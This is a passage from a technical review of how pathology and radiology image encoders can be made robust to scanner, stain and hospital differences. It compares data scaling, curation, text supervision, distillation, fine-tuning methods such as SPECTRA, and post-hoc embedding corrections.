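Two pairs of released encoders can be compared on robustness itself, Virchow with Virchow2 and H-optimus-0 with H-optimus-1. The encoders in each pair are the same size, but the newer one was trained on about twice as many slides. The three middle rows of the table come from Grisi and colleagues, and the last row from Marza and colleagues.

| | Virchow | Virchow2 | H-optimus-0 | H-optimus-1 |
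|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining slides | 1.5 million | 3.1 million | over 500,000 | over 1 million |
| Robustness index, Camelyon | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.659 | 0.664 |
| Hospital-dominated tiles | 22.1% | 12.9% | 31.5% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the hospital | 94.4% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Fall in F1 under attack | 41.0 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 58.0 |

On Camelyon, both newer encoders have a higher robustness index, a higher median margin and fewer hospital-dominated tiles. With these encoders, tiles of the same tissue lie closer together relative to tiles from the same hospital. The hospital can still be identified from a vote among each tile's nearest neighbours, and in both pairs this vote was correct slightly more often with the newer encoder.

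Other tests don't show a consistent benefit from the extra slides. H-optimus-1 lost far more accuracy under attack than H-optimus-0. Thiringer and colleagues found that Virchow2's embeddings were at least as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow's, and that H-optimus-1's were not clearly more stable than H-optimus-0's. Virchow was weaker in one respect, as the only encoder whose embeddings visibly separated the two Hamamatsu machines of the same model.

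Even the gains on Camelyon may not come from the number of slides. Virchow2 was also trained at four magnifications instead of one, with a modified version of DINOv2. A tile at 5×, the lowest of the four, covers 16 times the area of a tile with the same pixel dimensions at Virchow's 20×, so it shows tissue architecture that Virchow's training tiles did not. Bioptimus has not disclosed how it trained the second H-optimus model. At best, the pairs show a modest gain from doubling a collection that was already very large.

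### More scans from one institution

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma et al., 2025) measured the effect of quantity over a much wider range. The team, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, continued pretraining two existing encoders on chest X-rays from Mayo. RAD-DINO (87 million parameters) had been pretrained on X-rays alone, and MedImageInsight (360 million) had been pretrained to match medical images with text. The team trained each encoder on nested sets of 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million X-rays, then trained classifiers on the frozen encoders.

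They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most true cases with few false alarms. For 19 findings and a "no finding" category at Mayo, the average score followed

y = αxᵏ,

where x is the number of X-rays and k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Ten times as many X-rays therefore raised the score by about 2.8% and 0.9%. MedImageInsight reached 52.8 with all 3.5 million. If the curve continued, reaching 55 would take about 30 times as many, or more than 100 million X-rays.

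Ilse and colleagues conclude that simply collecting more images is a poor strategy and recommend focusing on tasks where models are weak. Some gains were larger than the average. For rib fractures, MedImageInsight's score rose from 45.1 to 51.8 after the extra training.

Training time also increased with the amount of data in these runs. The number of passes through the images stayed the same, so training took 20 minutes on the smallest set and about 41 hours on the largest. Some of the gain could come from longer training, and training repeatedly on the same 100,000 X-rays for 41 hours would show how much.

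Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, pretrained a ViT-B on 10%, 30% and 100% of 361,663 head CT scans from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They tested how well it detected bleeding, tumours and other conditions on scans from NYU and from outside collections. Results generally improved with more pretraining scans for both pretraining methods they tried.

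CQ500, an outside collection from India, was an exception. Scores on it hardly changed between 10% and 30% of the pretraining data, then jumped at 100%. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that small datasets especially need large-scale pretraining, but the CQ500 test set has only 236 scans, so the jump could be due to chance. In much of their testing, the team also fine-tuned the models on scans from the same outside collection they tested on, so better scores there do not necessarily mean a smaller drop at a hospital whose scans were not used in training.

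Pretraining on the full collection of hundreds of thousands of scans made the encoder more useful, but its embeddings still separated scans by manufacturer (Siemens or Toshiba) and by slice thickness. Every condition was also more common among the Toshiba scans, so the scanner could act as a confounder. The fine-tuned models still performed comparably on both manufacturers' scans.

### More varied sources

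Karasikov and colleagues came closest to varying the sources while holding the amount of training fixed. They trained a series of 86-million-parameter encoders for the same number of steps, so adding a collection changed the source of the tiles but not their number. Besides TCGA, they used 80,000 slides from the Netherlands Cancer Institute (NKI), 7,200 tumour slides from CPTAC and 25,000 slides from GTEx, which covers 23 tissue types from 838 donors.

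| Pretraining collections | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|
| TCGA | 0.753 |
| TCGA and NKI | 0.759 |
| TCGA and GTEx | 0.750 |
| TCGA and CPTAC | 0.744 |
| TCGA, CPTAC and GTEx | 0.742 |
| NKI, CPTAC and GTEx | 0.742 |
| All four | 0.768 |

The encoder trained on all four collections scored highest, but adding sources did not steadily raise the score. Adding CPTAC, GTEx or both to TCGA lowered it slightly. Each row is a single training run and the scores span only 0.026, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

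These scores could also miss the main benefit of variety. Adding slides from a second laboratory might leave accuracy on standard benchmarks unchanged but make the encoder more robust to a third laboratory's stain, which the experiment did not measure. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that more varied images helped more than a larger number of images, but they also measured accuracy rather than robustness.

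Released encoders give mixed evidence on whether training on slides from many hospitals produces robust embeddings. Midnight-12k was trained only on TCGA, a small dataset with slides from many hospitals, and has a better median margin than several encoders trained on far more slides, even if part of its lead comes from overlap with the test data. Phikon was also trained only on TCGA, but its margins are among the worst. Its result shows that slides from many hospitals are not enough to make embeddings robust, but not that variety is useless, because Phikon is also much smaller than Midnight-12k and its developers trained it differently.

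Grandhi and colleagues tested the effect of tissue variety by removing all breast slides, about a tenth of the collection, and retraining their encoder. The mean score on breast-related tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.824, while the mean on other tasks changed little, from 0.784 to 0.780. They attribute the difference to the missing breast tissue.

That explanation depends heavily on BreakHis, where the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.87. The score fell almost as far, to 0.88, when the team trained on a random quarter of all slides, including breast slides. In a different benchmark suite, the BreakHis F1 scores of two versions of OpenMidnight trained on the full collection differed by 10 points. BreakHis scores seem to change a lot with almost any change in training, so they are weak evidence for the value of one particular tissue.

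### Cleaner and better-chosen images

A simple form of curation is to discard tiles with little information. Karasikov and colleagues kept a tile only if at least 60% of its pixels fell within a set range of hue, saturation and brightness, which excludes tiles that are mostly fat. They took this filter from Virchow2, along with a change to the loss function that stops embeddings from crowding together.

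Training failed to converge with neither the filter nor the changed loss. The mean score was 0.704 with the filter alone and 0.754 with the changed loss alone. The final recipe, which combined the two with random changes of stain colour, scored 0.753. The filter allowed training to converge with the original loss, but there is no sign that it improved accuracy with the changed loss.

A colour filter could even reduce robustness. If one laboratory's slides are unusually dark or pale, more of their tiles may fall outside the accepted range, leaving fewer training examples of the stain variation that the encoder needs to learn to ignore. Whether this happens in TCGA is an open question, but it could easily be checked by counting the rejected tiles from each hospital.

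Karasikov and colleagues also shifted the stain colours of training tiles at random, which simulates variety without collecting more data. They report little effect on accuracy in most tasks, but credit the shifts with raising the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity from 0.367 to 0.376. That run also added the tile filter, so the gain may not come from the shifts alone. They kept the shifts, hoping to make the encoder more robust to differences in staining, but did not test this.

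Models trained on the same slides can still behave differently. Midnight-12k and OpenMidnight 1.1 have the same architecture, and their developers used about 12,000 TCGA slides with the same kind of filter. Yet the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 2.9 percentage points for classifiers built on Midnight-12k and 5.8 for those built on OpenMidnight 1.1. The training runs differed in length, batch size and strength of colour changes, among other things.

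Selecting images more carefully may still be the most efficient way to use a large archive. Ilse and colleagues suggest filtering and active learning, in which software picks the images likely to teach a model the most, but tested neither. The filtering experiments in pathology measured accuracy, so they cannot show whether cleaner tiles reduce the gap between hospitals.

### Images from the hospital where the model will work

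Training on local images has the strongest experimental support of the four proposals, at least for performance at the hospital that supplies them. For identifying findings on Mayo's own X-rays, 30,000 local images were enough for MedImageInsight to beat its original, openly released version, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000 to beat its own. Both encoders needed about 100,000 to improve on their original versions at recognising tubes and lines, such as breathing tubes and catheters.

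Ilse and colleagues also tested the encoders on two outside collections, VinDr and RANZCR-CLiP. VinDr has about 9,000 X-rays labelled with findings. RANZCR-CLiP has about 17,000 X-rays on which the model must outline tubes and lines. It is scored by the distance between the true and predicted outlines, so lower is better. The table compares the original encoders with those trained on all 3.5 million Mayo X-rays. The distances are averages over four types of tube, recalculated from the individual results because the paper's column of averages repeats the figures for breathing tubes.

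| Test | MedImageInsight, original | After Mayo X-rays and reports | RAD-DINO, original | After Mayo X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings at Mayo (AUPRC) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Findings on VinDr (AUPRC) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Tubes on RANZCR-CLiP (distance) | 54 | 41 | 34 | 26 |

RAD-DINO gained 0.8 points at Mayo and lost 2.5 on VinDr, where its score for an enlarged heart fell from 83.2 to 77.9. More Mayo X-rays tended to give worse results. Ilse and colleagues see signs of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. They suspect that the original RAD-DINO had learned from images more like VinDr's.

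This is a serious drawback for any model used at more than one hospital. The classifiers in this test were trained on VinDr images, so they could adapt to them, but they still could not make up for what the encoder had lost. A classifier trained at Mayo and used unchanged at another hospital could not adapt to that hospital's images at all.

Local training does not always cause this loss, however. MedImageInsight improved on VinDr, but only after training on more than 100,000 Mayo X-rays, and both encoders improved at outlining tubes on RANZCR-CLiP. The VinDr test set has only about 900 images. A hospital that adapts an encoder to its own scans should expect a gain on those scans and test separately for losses on data from elsewhere.

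Local labels can also be too few to help. For each outside collection, Zhu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned at NYU, used without further training, with models fine-tuned on that collection. Local fine-tuning was better for the two larger collections, but the NYU model did better on CQ500, which had only 1,120 scans for training.

Training an encoder on a hospital's own images adapts it to that hospital but does not necessarily make it robust to images from unfamiliar ones. If the hospital later replaces its scanners, the adapted encoder may have the same problem with the new images.

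### Captions, reports and labels

Training on images paired with text is a separate proposal, because it changes what the encoder learns from each image. In contrastive training, the encoder must match each image in a batch with its own text. Write uᵢ for the embedding of image i, vⱼ for the embedding of text j, N for the number of pairs and τ for a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is

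L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)],

which is small when each image lies closer to its own text than to the others. A caption usually describes the tissue and leaves out the scanner, so features of the scanner seldom help with the match. They could help if each hospital wrote its reports in a recognisable style, in which case text might strengthen the hospital's signature.

The best evidence in pathology comes from comparing UNI with CONCHv1.5, an encoder of the same size that started from UNI's weights. In the Camelyon tests by Grisi and colleagues, accuracy in identifying the hospital fell from 99.9% for UNI to 91.3% for CONCHv1.5, while accuracy in recognising tumour fell only from 98.2% to 97.1%. The robustness index rose from 0.108 to 0.774.

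The captions came with new images, though, so the text may not be the cause. Thiringer and colleagues favour the images as the explanation, and think the CONCH models are robust to scanner differences mainly because they learned from more diverse material. For CONCH, this included over 1.1 million image-caption pairs from figures in medical papers. They did not test this explanation, but continuing UNI's training on the same figures without the captions would separate the effect of the images from that of the captions.

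Training on text does not guarantee robustness either. MUSK, another encoder of the same size trained on images and text, has a median margin of only 0.04 on Camelyon, and the hospital can be identified from its embeddings with 98.3% accuracy. Encoders trained with text also did worse in Marza and colleagues' attack tests.

In the Karolinska tests on breast cancer, the two CONCH models gave the most consistent predictions across scanners on four of the five tasks. They were not the most accurate, but all the transformers had similar AUCs. A hospital with several scanners might reasonably accept a slightly lower AUC for more consistent predictions, but Thiringer and colleagues did not consider any of the encoders robust enough.

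On X-rays, MedImageInsight's VinDr score rose, while the score of RAD-DINO, which learned without text, fell. Training on text may explain the difference, but MedImageInsight also has four times as many parameters, a different architecture and an original score 8 points lower, which left more room to improve. RAD-DINO was better at outlining tubes, perhaps because radiologists' reports often omit tubes or mention them only briefly.

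To fill that gap, Ilse and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names of tubes and lines from the reports, then added these labels to MedImageInsight's training. The labels cut its average distance on RANZCR-CLiP from 41 to 36 and made almost no difference to findings at Mayo. On VinDr, the average score rose from 58.9 to 60.7, with clear gains for an enlarged heart and thickened pleura, although the labels cover neither. Patients with tubes tend to be sicker, so the encoder may have learned to treat a tube as a sign of severe disease. Ilse and colleagues warn that this could be a shortcut and might fail at a hospital where the relationship between tubes and disease is different.

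## Distillation and fine-tuning that make models of a given size more robust

Comparing one encoder before and after extra training keeps its parameter count and original training slides fixed, which avoids most of the confounding in comparisons of different released encoders. If the extra training makes the encoder much more robust, its size was not what limited its robustness. Distillation experiments go further by producing a smaller model and testing whether it remains as robust. All the experiments below use tissue slides, so their results may not apply to radiology.

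### H0-mini and its teacher

Filiot and colleagues made H0-mini by distillation, training a student network with 86 million parameters to reproduce the outputs of H-optimus-0, an already trained teacher with 1.1 billion parameters.

The main loss has the same form as DINOv2's, except that the teacher is already trained instead of being a moving average of the student. A second loss compares the networks patch by patch within each altered view of a tile:

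L = (1/2P) Σₚ [H(t₁ₚ, s₁ₚ) + H(t₂ₚ, s₂ₚ)],

where P is the number of patches, H is again the cross-entropy, and t₁ₚ and s₁ₚ are the teacher's and student's outputs for patch p in the first view. Unlike DINOv2, this method hides no patches from the student.

The team trained H0-mini on the same 43 million TCGA tiles used to train Phikon. Both encoders are ViT-Bs, so they differ mainly in that H0-mini was distilled from a teacher model, while Phikon was trained from scratch.

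Filiot and colleagues tested robustness on PLISM, a public dataset of 46 types of human tissue. Its creators stained adjacent sections of the same tissue block in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines, producing 91 slides. Filiot's team aligned the slides and cut each into 16,278 tiles at the same positions. For each pair of slides, they measured how often a tile's counterpart on the other slide was among its ten nearest neighbours. The table gives the median over slide pairs.

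| Encoder | Parameters | Different scanner | Different stain | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 86 million | 86% | 32% | 18% |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 74% | 33% | 17% |
| CONCH | about 90 million | 75% | 24% | 16% |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 61% | 31% | 16% |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 50% | 19% | 5% |
| Phikon | 86 million | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |

H0-mini found the right tile across scanners 86% of the time, compared with only 13% for Phikon. Neither model size nor the tiles used in training can explain that gap, but H0-mini also learned indirectly from the half million slides used to train its teacher, and Phikon's developers used an older training method.

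H0-mini also did better than its teacher when only the scanner changed, and about as well when the stain changed. Its cosine similarity across stains was higher than its teacher's (0.83 against 0.73), but high similarity doesn't guarantee that a model finds the right tile. Phikon rarely did, even though its similarity across scanners was 0.81.

H0-mini's advantage over its teacher, H-optimus-0, varies in other tests too. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues found a median margin of 0.17 for H0-mini and 0.05 for H-optimus-0. For the worst tenth of tiles, the average margins were almost the same, at −0.16 and −0.15, so the most vulnerable tiles did not benefit. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports nearly equal robustness index (RI) scores, averaged over the three PathoROB datasets, of 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for H-optimus-0.

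Filiot and colleagues also tested whether predictions agreed when the same breast tumours had different stains or scans. They used the concordance correlation coefficient,

C = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²),

where x and y are the two sets of predictions, s_xy is their covariance, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The last term lowers the score when one scanner gives higher probabilities throughout, a shift that AUC can't detect. For inherited BRCA mutations at one French cancer centre, agreement was 0.92 with H0-mini and 0.42 with H-optimus-0, although their AUCs were close (0.69 and 0.66). For oestrogen receptor status at the same centre, both encoders reached 0.97.

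These cohorts are private, and the team included employees of the companies behind the two encoders. H0-mini's predictions shifted noticeably between scanners in the Stockholm tests by Thiringer and colleagues, so its consistency in the French data may not hold everywhere.

Distillation also had drawbacks. H0-mini predicted gene activity less accurately than its teacher, with a mean correlation of 0.404 compared with 0.422, though it still did better than Phikon, at 0.378. Distilling H0-mini took 1.7 times as long as training a ViT-B from scratch, because the large teacher also had to process the tiles.

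An 86-million-parameter encoder can therefore be about as robust as one with 1.1 billion, and on some measures more so. But H0-mini learned from a large model, so its success does not show that developers could reach the same robustness without training one. *DistillPath* (2026) gives some evidence on whether the teacher must be large. It trained a 22-million-parameter student separately with each of four teachers, which had 86 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Every version improved on the student's starting point, including on PLISM, and the best teacher depended on the task.

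### SPECTRA, step by step

Developers can also make an existing encoder more robust without a teacher model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces SPECTRA, a short fine-tuning procedure, and applies it to seven encoders.

The training images come from PLISM. The team set aside two scanners and three stains for testing, which left 50 combinations of scanner and stain for training. Each training step uses two of these combinations and 900 positions in the tissue, with one tile per position from each combination. The encoder is trained to match a tile from the first combination to the tile from the same position among the 900 from the second.

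All 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so the encoder can't find the match by recognising either and has to rely on the tissue. The loss is essentially the one that contrastive training uses to match images with captions, with the second tile in place of the caption.

A small example with three candidates shows how it works. SPECTRA divides each cosine similarity by 0.07 before taking the exponential. Suppose the similarities are 0.70 for the correct tile and 0.77 and 0.56 for the others. The correct tile then gets a probability of

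1 / (1 + e¹ + e⁻²) = 0.26,

and the loss is −log 0.26, or about 1.35. If training changes the similarities to 0.84, 0.70 and 0.56, the probability rises to 0.87 and the loss drops to 0.14. Pulling the matching tiles together lowers the loss, and so does pushing different tissue apart. An encoder that placed every tile at the same point would do badly.

The team did not retrain the encoders' original weights. It used LoRA, a method that adds a small trainable adapter to each large weight matrix. If W is the original matrix, the adapted network uses

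W + BA,

where B has only 32 columns and A only 32 rows. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, B and A hold about 98,000 numbers, compared with 2.36 million in W. Across the seven encoders, the adapters held 2.7 to 4.4% as many weights as the original network. After training, the team added BA into W, so the finished encoder has exactly its original size.

Fine-tuning was also brief. The team checked the encoders every 50 steps and selected only versions from steps 100 to 200. By then, an encoder had processed at most 360,000 tile images, less than half the number available for training.

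### Robustness index before and after fine-tuning

The company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders, five of which are also in the SPECTRA study. The table gives the average RI over the three PathoROB datasets before and after each team's fine-tuning. The starting values differ slightly because they come from separate measurements. AquaViT is Waiv's own ViT-B, so its parameter count is the standard figure for a ViT-B.

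| Encoder | Parameters | SPECTRA | Waiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 86 million | – | 0.476 → 0.630 |
| H0-mini | 86 million | – | 0.814 → 0.868 |
| AquaViT | about 86 million | – | 0.793 → 0.875 |
| Phikon-v2 | 307 million | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.469 → 0.806 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 0.815 → 0.890 | – |
| Virchow2 | 632 million | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.858 → 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | 681 million | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.757 → 0.908 |
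| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | – | 0.622 → 0.885 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 1.1 billion | 0.600 → 0.888 | – |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.811 → 0.917 |
| Midnight-12k | 1.1 billion | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.759 → 0.924 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 1.13 billion | – | 0.886 → 0.918 |

The index rose for every encoder. With SPECTRA, the gains ranged from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2, and six of the seven encoders finished between 0.888 and 0.909. Most of the original differences between those six disappeared without any change in size, so those differences must have come largely from how the developers trained the encoders.

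The SPECTRA gains are biased somewhat upward because the team used PathoROB both to choose when to stop training and to measure the improvement. The SPECTRA paper acknowledges this bias. Choosing among a few checkpoints can't plausibly produce a gain of 0.366, but it may account for part of Virchow2's gain of 0.048.

Phikon-v2, the smallest of the seven, finished at 0.836, clearly below the rest. Its 307 million parameters may be too few to reach 0.9, but it also started lowest. Most of its shortfall comes from Camelyon, where its index rose from 0.023 to 0.775 while Virchow2 reached 0.916. The gap was smaller on oesophageal tissue, where Phikon-v2 finished at 0.939 and Virchow2 at 0.969. Adding adapter weights does not seem to help, since varying the adapters' width from 8 to 128 produced no consistent trend for Phikon-v2.

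The team found no such gap in another test, where each encoder had to find a tile's counterpart among 256 candidates under combinations of scanner and stain left out of training. When only the scanner differed, Phikon-v2 improved from 85.8% to 99.5%, and the other six encoders finished between 99.1% and 99.7%. When only the stain differed, Phikon-v2 reached 89.7%, within the range of the larger encoders. The tissue positions were the same as in training, so this test covers new scanning and staining conditions but not new tissue.

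Waiv's results are stronger evidence that size matters. The four encoders with 307 million parameters or fewer all finished below the six with more than 600 million. If size were unrelated to the final score, the four smallest encoders would all finish last only once in 210 times. Starting scores don't fully explain this result, because H0-mini and AquaViT began well above Prov-GigaPath and finished slightly below it.

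The encoders are not independent, though, since Phikon and Phikon-v2, which have the two lowest final scores, come from the same developer. AquaViT finished only 0.01 below Prov-GigaPath, which has about 13 times as many parameters. H0-mini and AquaViT finished about 0.04 below the average for the six larger encoders, whereas fine-tuning raised Prov-GigaPath's score by 0.26 without enlarging it. The results fit a modest benefit from size up to about 600 million parameters but show no clear benefit above that, since Virchow2 finished level with most of the billion-parameter encoders.

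Waiv's method can't be checked the way SPECTRA can. The SPECTRA team found that, as of September 2026, Waiv's preprint had no method section and did not describe the loss, the training images or which weights Waiv trained. Waiv has released Phaet and Mascaret, its fine-tuned versions of Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k. Other researchers can test these two encoders but can't repeat the fine-tuning. The smaller encoders may therefore have done worse because the settings suited larger ones.

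### Accuracy and calibration after fine-tuning

A more robust encoder is useful only if it still recognises disease. SPECTRA slightly raised the average accuracy of gene activity predictions for all seven encoders, and raised their mean AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks from CPTAC by 0.009 to 0.038. Fine-tuned Phikon-v2 reached a mean AUC of 0.687, higher than any of the other six encoders before fine-tuning, including three with 1.1 billion parameters.

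The fine-tuned encoders also withstood worst-case noise better, although SPECTRA does not train on such noise. In the attack test from *THUNDER*, fine-tuning reduced every encoder's F1 loss by about 6 to 9 points. H-optimus-0 still lost the most, at 37.7 points.

Calibration got worse for four of the seven encoders, and for three of them (Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h) the change exceeded the variation between training runs. The largest increase in calibration error was for UNI2-h on a breast cancer dataset, where the average error grew from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points, though that figure is uncertain because the test set has only 132 images. UNI2-h's F1 on the same dataset rose by 2.4 points, which shows that classification can improve while the probabilities become less reliable. Thiringer and colleagues had found that probabilities for the same slide differed between scanners, but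 the team did not measure whether this agreement improved.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports no trade-off between robustness and performance, which is true on average but not for every encoder and task. Calibration worsened for five of the ten encoders. It improved for UNI2-h, the opposite of the SPECTRA result, so whether calibration worsens may depend more on the procedure than on the encoder.

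The three smallest encoders, Phikon, H0-mini and AquaViT, also lost 0.3 to 1.1 points of F1 with a linear probe on *THUNDER*'s tile datasets, while six of the seven larger encoders gained. But all three improved at predicting gene activity and on slide-level tasks, so the pattern is only weak evidence that a small network has less capacity for both robustness and fine detail.

### Corrections that leave the encoder frozen

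Some methods correct the embeddings after a frozen encoder has produced them. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* introduces one called ScanGen, which passes the embeddings through a small projection network before the final classifier. With d for cosine distance between projected embeddings, its loss for a pair of specimens m and n and a pair of scanners 1 and 2 is

L = (1 − α) d(m₁, m₂)² + α max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))².

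The first term pulls together two scans of the same specimen, and the second pushes apart scans of different specimens made on the same machine until they are at least r apart. The constant α balances the two terms. The projection network learns from this loss and the diagnostic task together.

The team tested ScanGen on predicting EGFR mutations, which guide lung cancer treatment. They trained the scanner correction on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others, each scanned on six machines. Variation in the table is the standard deviation of a specimen's six raw scores divided by the absolute value of their mean, averaged over specimens.

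| Encoder | Parameters | Variation without ScanGen | With ScanGen | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 86 million | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 307 million | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 632 million | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1.1 billion | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 1.1 billion | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

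Phikon, the smallest encoder, ended with the most consistent predictions, while Prov-GigaPath improved least and ended with the least consistent ones. Phikon had the lowest RI after fine-tuning in Waiv's comparison, so a low RI does not rule out consistent predictions. H-optimus-0 remained the most accurate at detecting the mutation.

The variation score can be very large for a specimen whose raw scores barely differ if those scores average close to zero (a probability near 0.5). ScanGen could therefore lower the variation score partly by moving raw scores away from zero. The study also covers only one task, and a hospital would have to train a new projection network for each diagnosis.

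Training the correction on three types of scanner reduced variation by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five types. Pairs of similar scanners, such as two from Leica, helped little. These results support the use of varied data more directly than most of the pretraining experiments do, because the team measured consistency across scanners as well as accuracy.

Adversarial training reduces hospital signals without repeated scans of the same tissue. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, placed a trainable adapter after a frozen encoder and added a classifier trained to identify the hospital. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the adapter, so the adapter learns to make hospitals harder to tell apart. Zhang reports that hospitals became much harder to identify and that disease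 classification held steady or improved.

Both methods need training data from several scanners or hospitals. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, wanted to correct a new slide using only that slide. Their method, SlideRuler, first uses rescanned slides to find the directions in which embeddings move when the scanner changes. It then corrects one region of a new slide in three steps:

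1. It matches the slide's other regions to similar tissue from a reference scanner, ignoring the scanner-sensitive directions.
2. It takes the median displacement between those regions and their matches.
3. It uses that displacement to predict the shift in the region of interest, and subtracts the prediction.

SlideRuler was tested on 48 slides, each scanned on five machines, with two encoders of 22 million parameters. One was *DistillPath-IS16-HOpt0*, which Kaspar and colleagues distilled from H-optimus-0. The correction reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue on different scanners by 21.1% and 38.5%, and by 16.3% and 25.6% for scanners left out of training.

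Little of the improvement came from the slide itself. When Hou and Huang replaced the other regions with regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner, more than 90% of it remained. For one encoder, a simpler correction shared by all slides brought the embeddings closer together than SlideRuler did. Because both encoders are the same size, the experiment can't show whether larger ones need less correction. Hou and Huang also did not test whether diagnoses on real slides became more consistent.

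### Removing biology with the hospital signal

Any of these methods could remove information about disease along with information about the hospital. The risk is greatest when the two are associated in the training data. Suppose 90 of hospital A's 100 tiles show tumour, and only 10 of hospital B's 100 do. Tumour status alone would then predict the hospital correctly 90% of the time, so an adapter that made the hospital impossible to predict would also have to remove information about the tumour. Taking equal numbers of tumour and healthy tiles from each hospital avoids this problem, but hospitals can still differ in other ways, such as tumour grade and patients' ages.

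Repeated scans of one slide are safer to treat as identical than different stains are, because the disease is the same in every scan. PLISM's stains are on neighbouring sections, which share tissue structure but not exactly the same cells. The SPECTRA team warns that treating such tiles as identical may teach an encoder to ignore real biological differences. Colour can matter too, since pathologists treat unusually dark nuclei as one sign of cancer.

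There is some evidence that fine-tuning with SPECTRA makes encoders worse at some tasks. In identifying 32 cancer types in a TCGA dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of encoder and test, by an average of 5 points. In lung squamous cell carcinoma, the AUC for predicting tumour grade fell for all seven encoders, by 0.016 to 0.085. These seven results come from the same patients, so they are not independent, but a loss is plausible because grading depends on fine cellular detail that mismatched sections could suppress.

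A more favourable explanation for the fall on the TCGA dataset is that fine-tuning removed a shortcut. Each TCGA site code pairs one institution with one cancer type, so an encoder can use traces of the laboratory to guess the cancer type. Removing those traces would lower the score even if the encoder recognised the tissue as well as before. The team can't tell which explanation is right. It would help to test the original and fine-tuned encoders on the same cancer types from hospitals outside the classifier's training data, where the shortcut should no longer work. If the fine-tuned encoder still did worse, it would probably have lost biological information.

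Fine-tuning can make the disease signal easier to find for coarser distinctions, such as whether a tile contains tumour. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* uses the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well the main clusters in Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node tiles match the tiles' hospitals and tumour status. After Waiv's fine-tuning, agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and agreement with tumour status rose from 0.00 to 0.67, although none of the hospitals had supplied images for fine-tuning. The encoder could still have lost the finer detail needed for grading.
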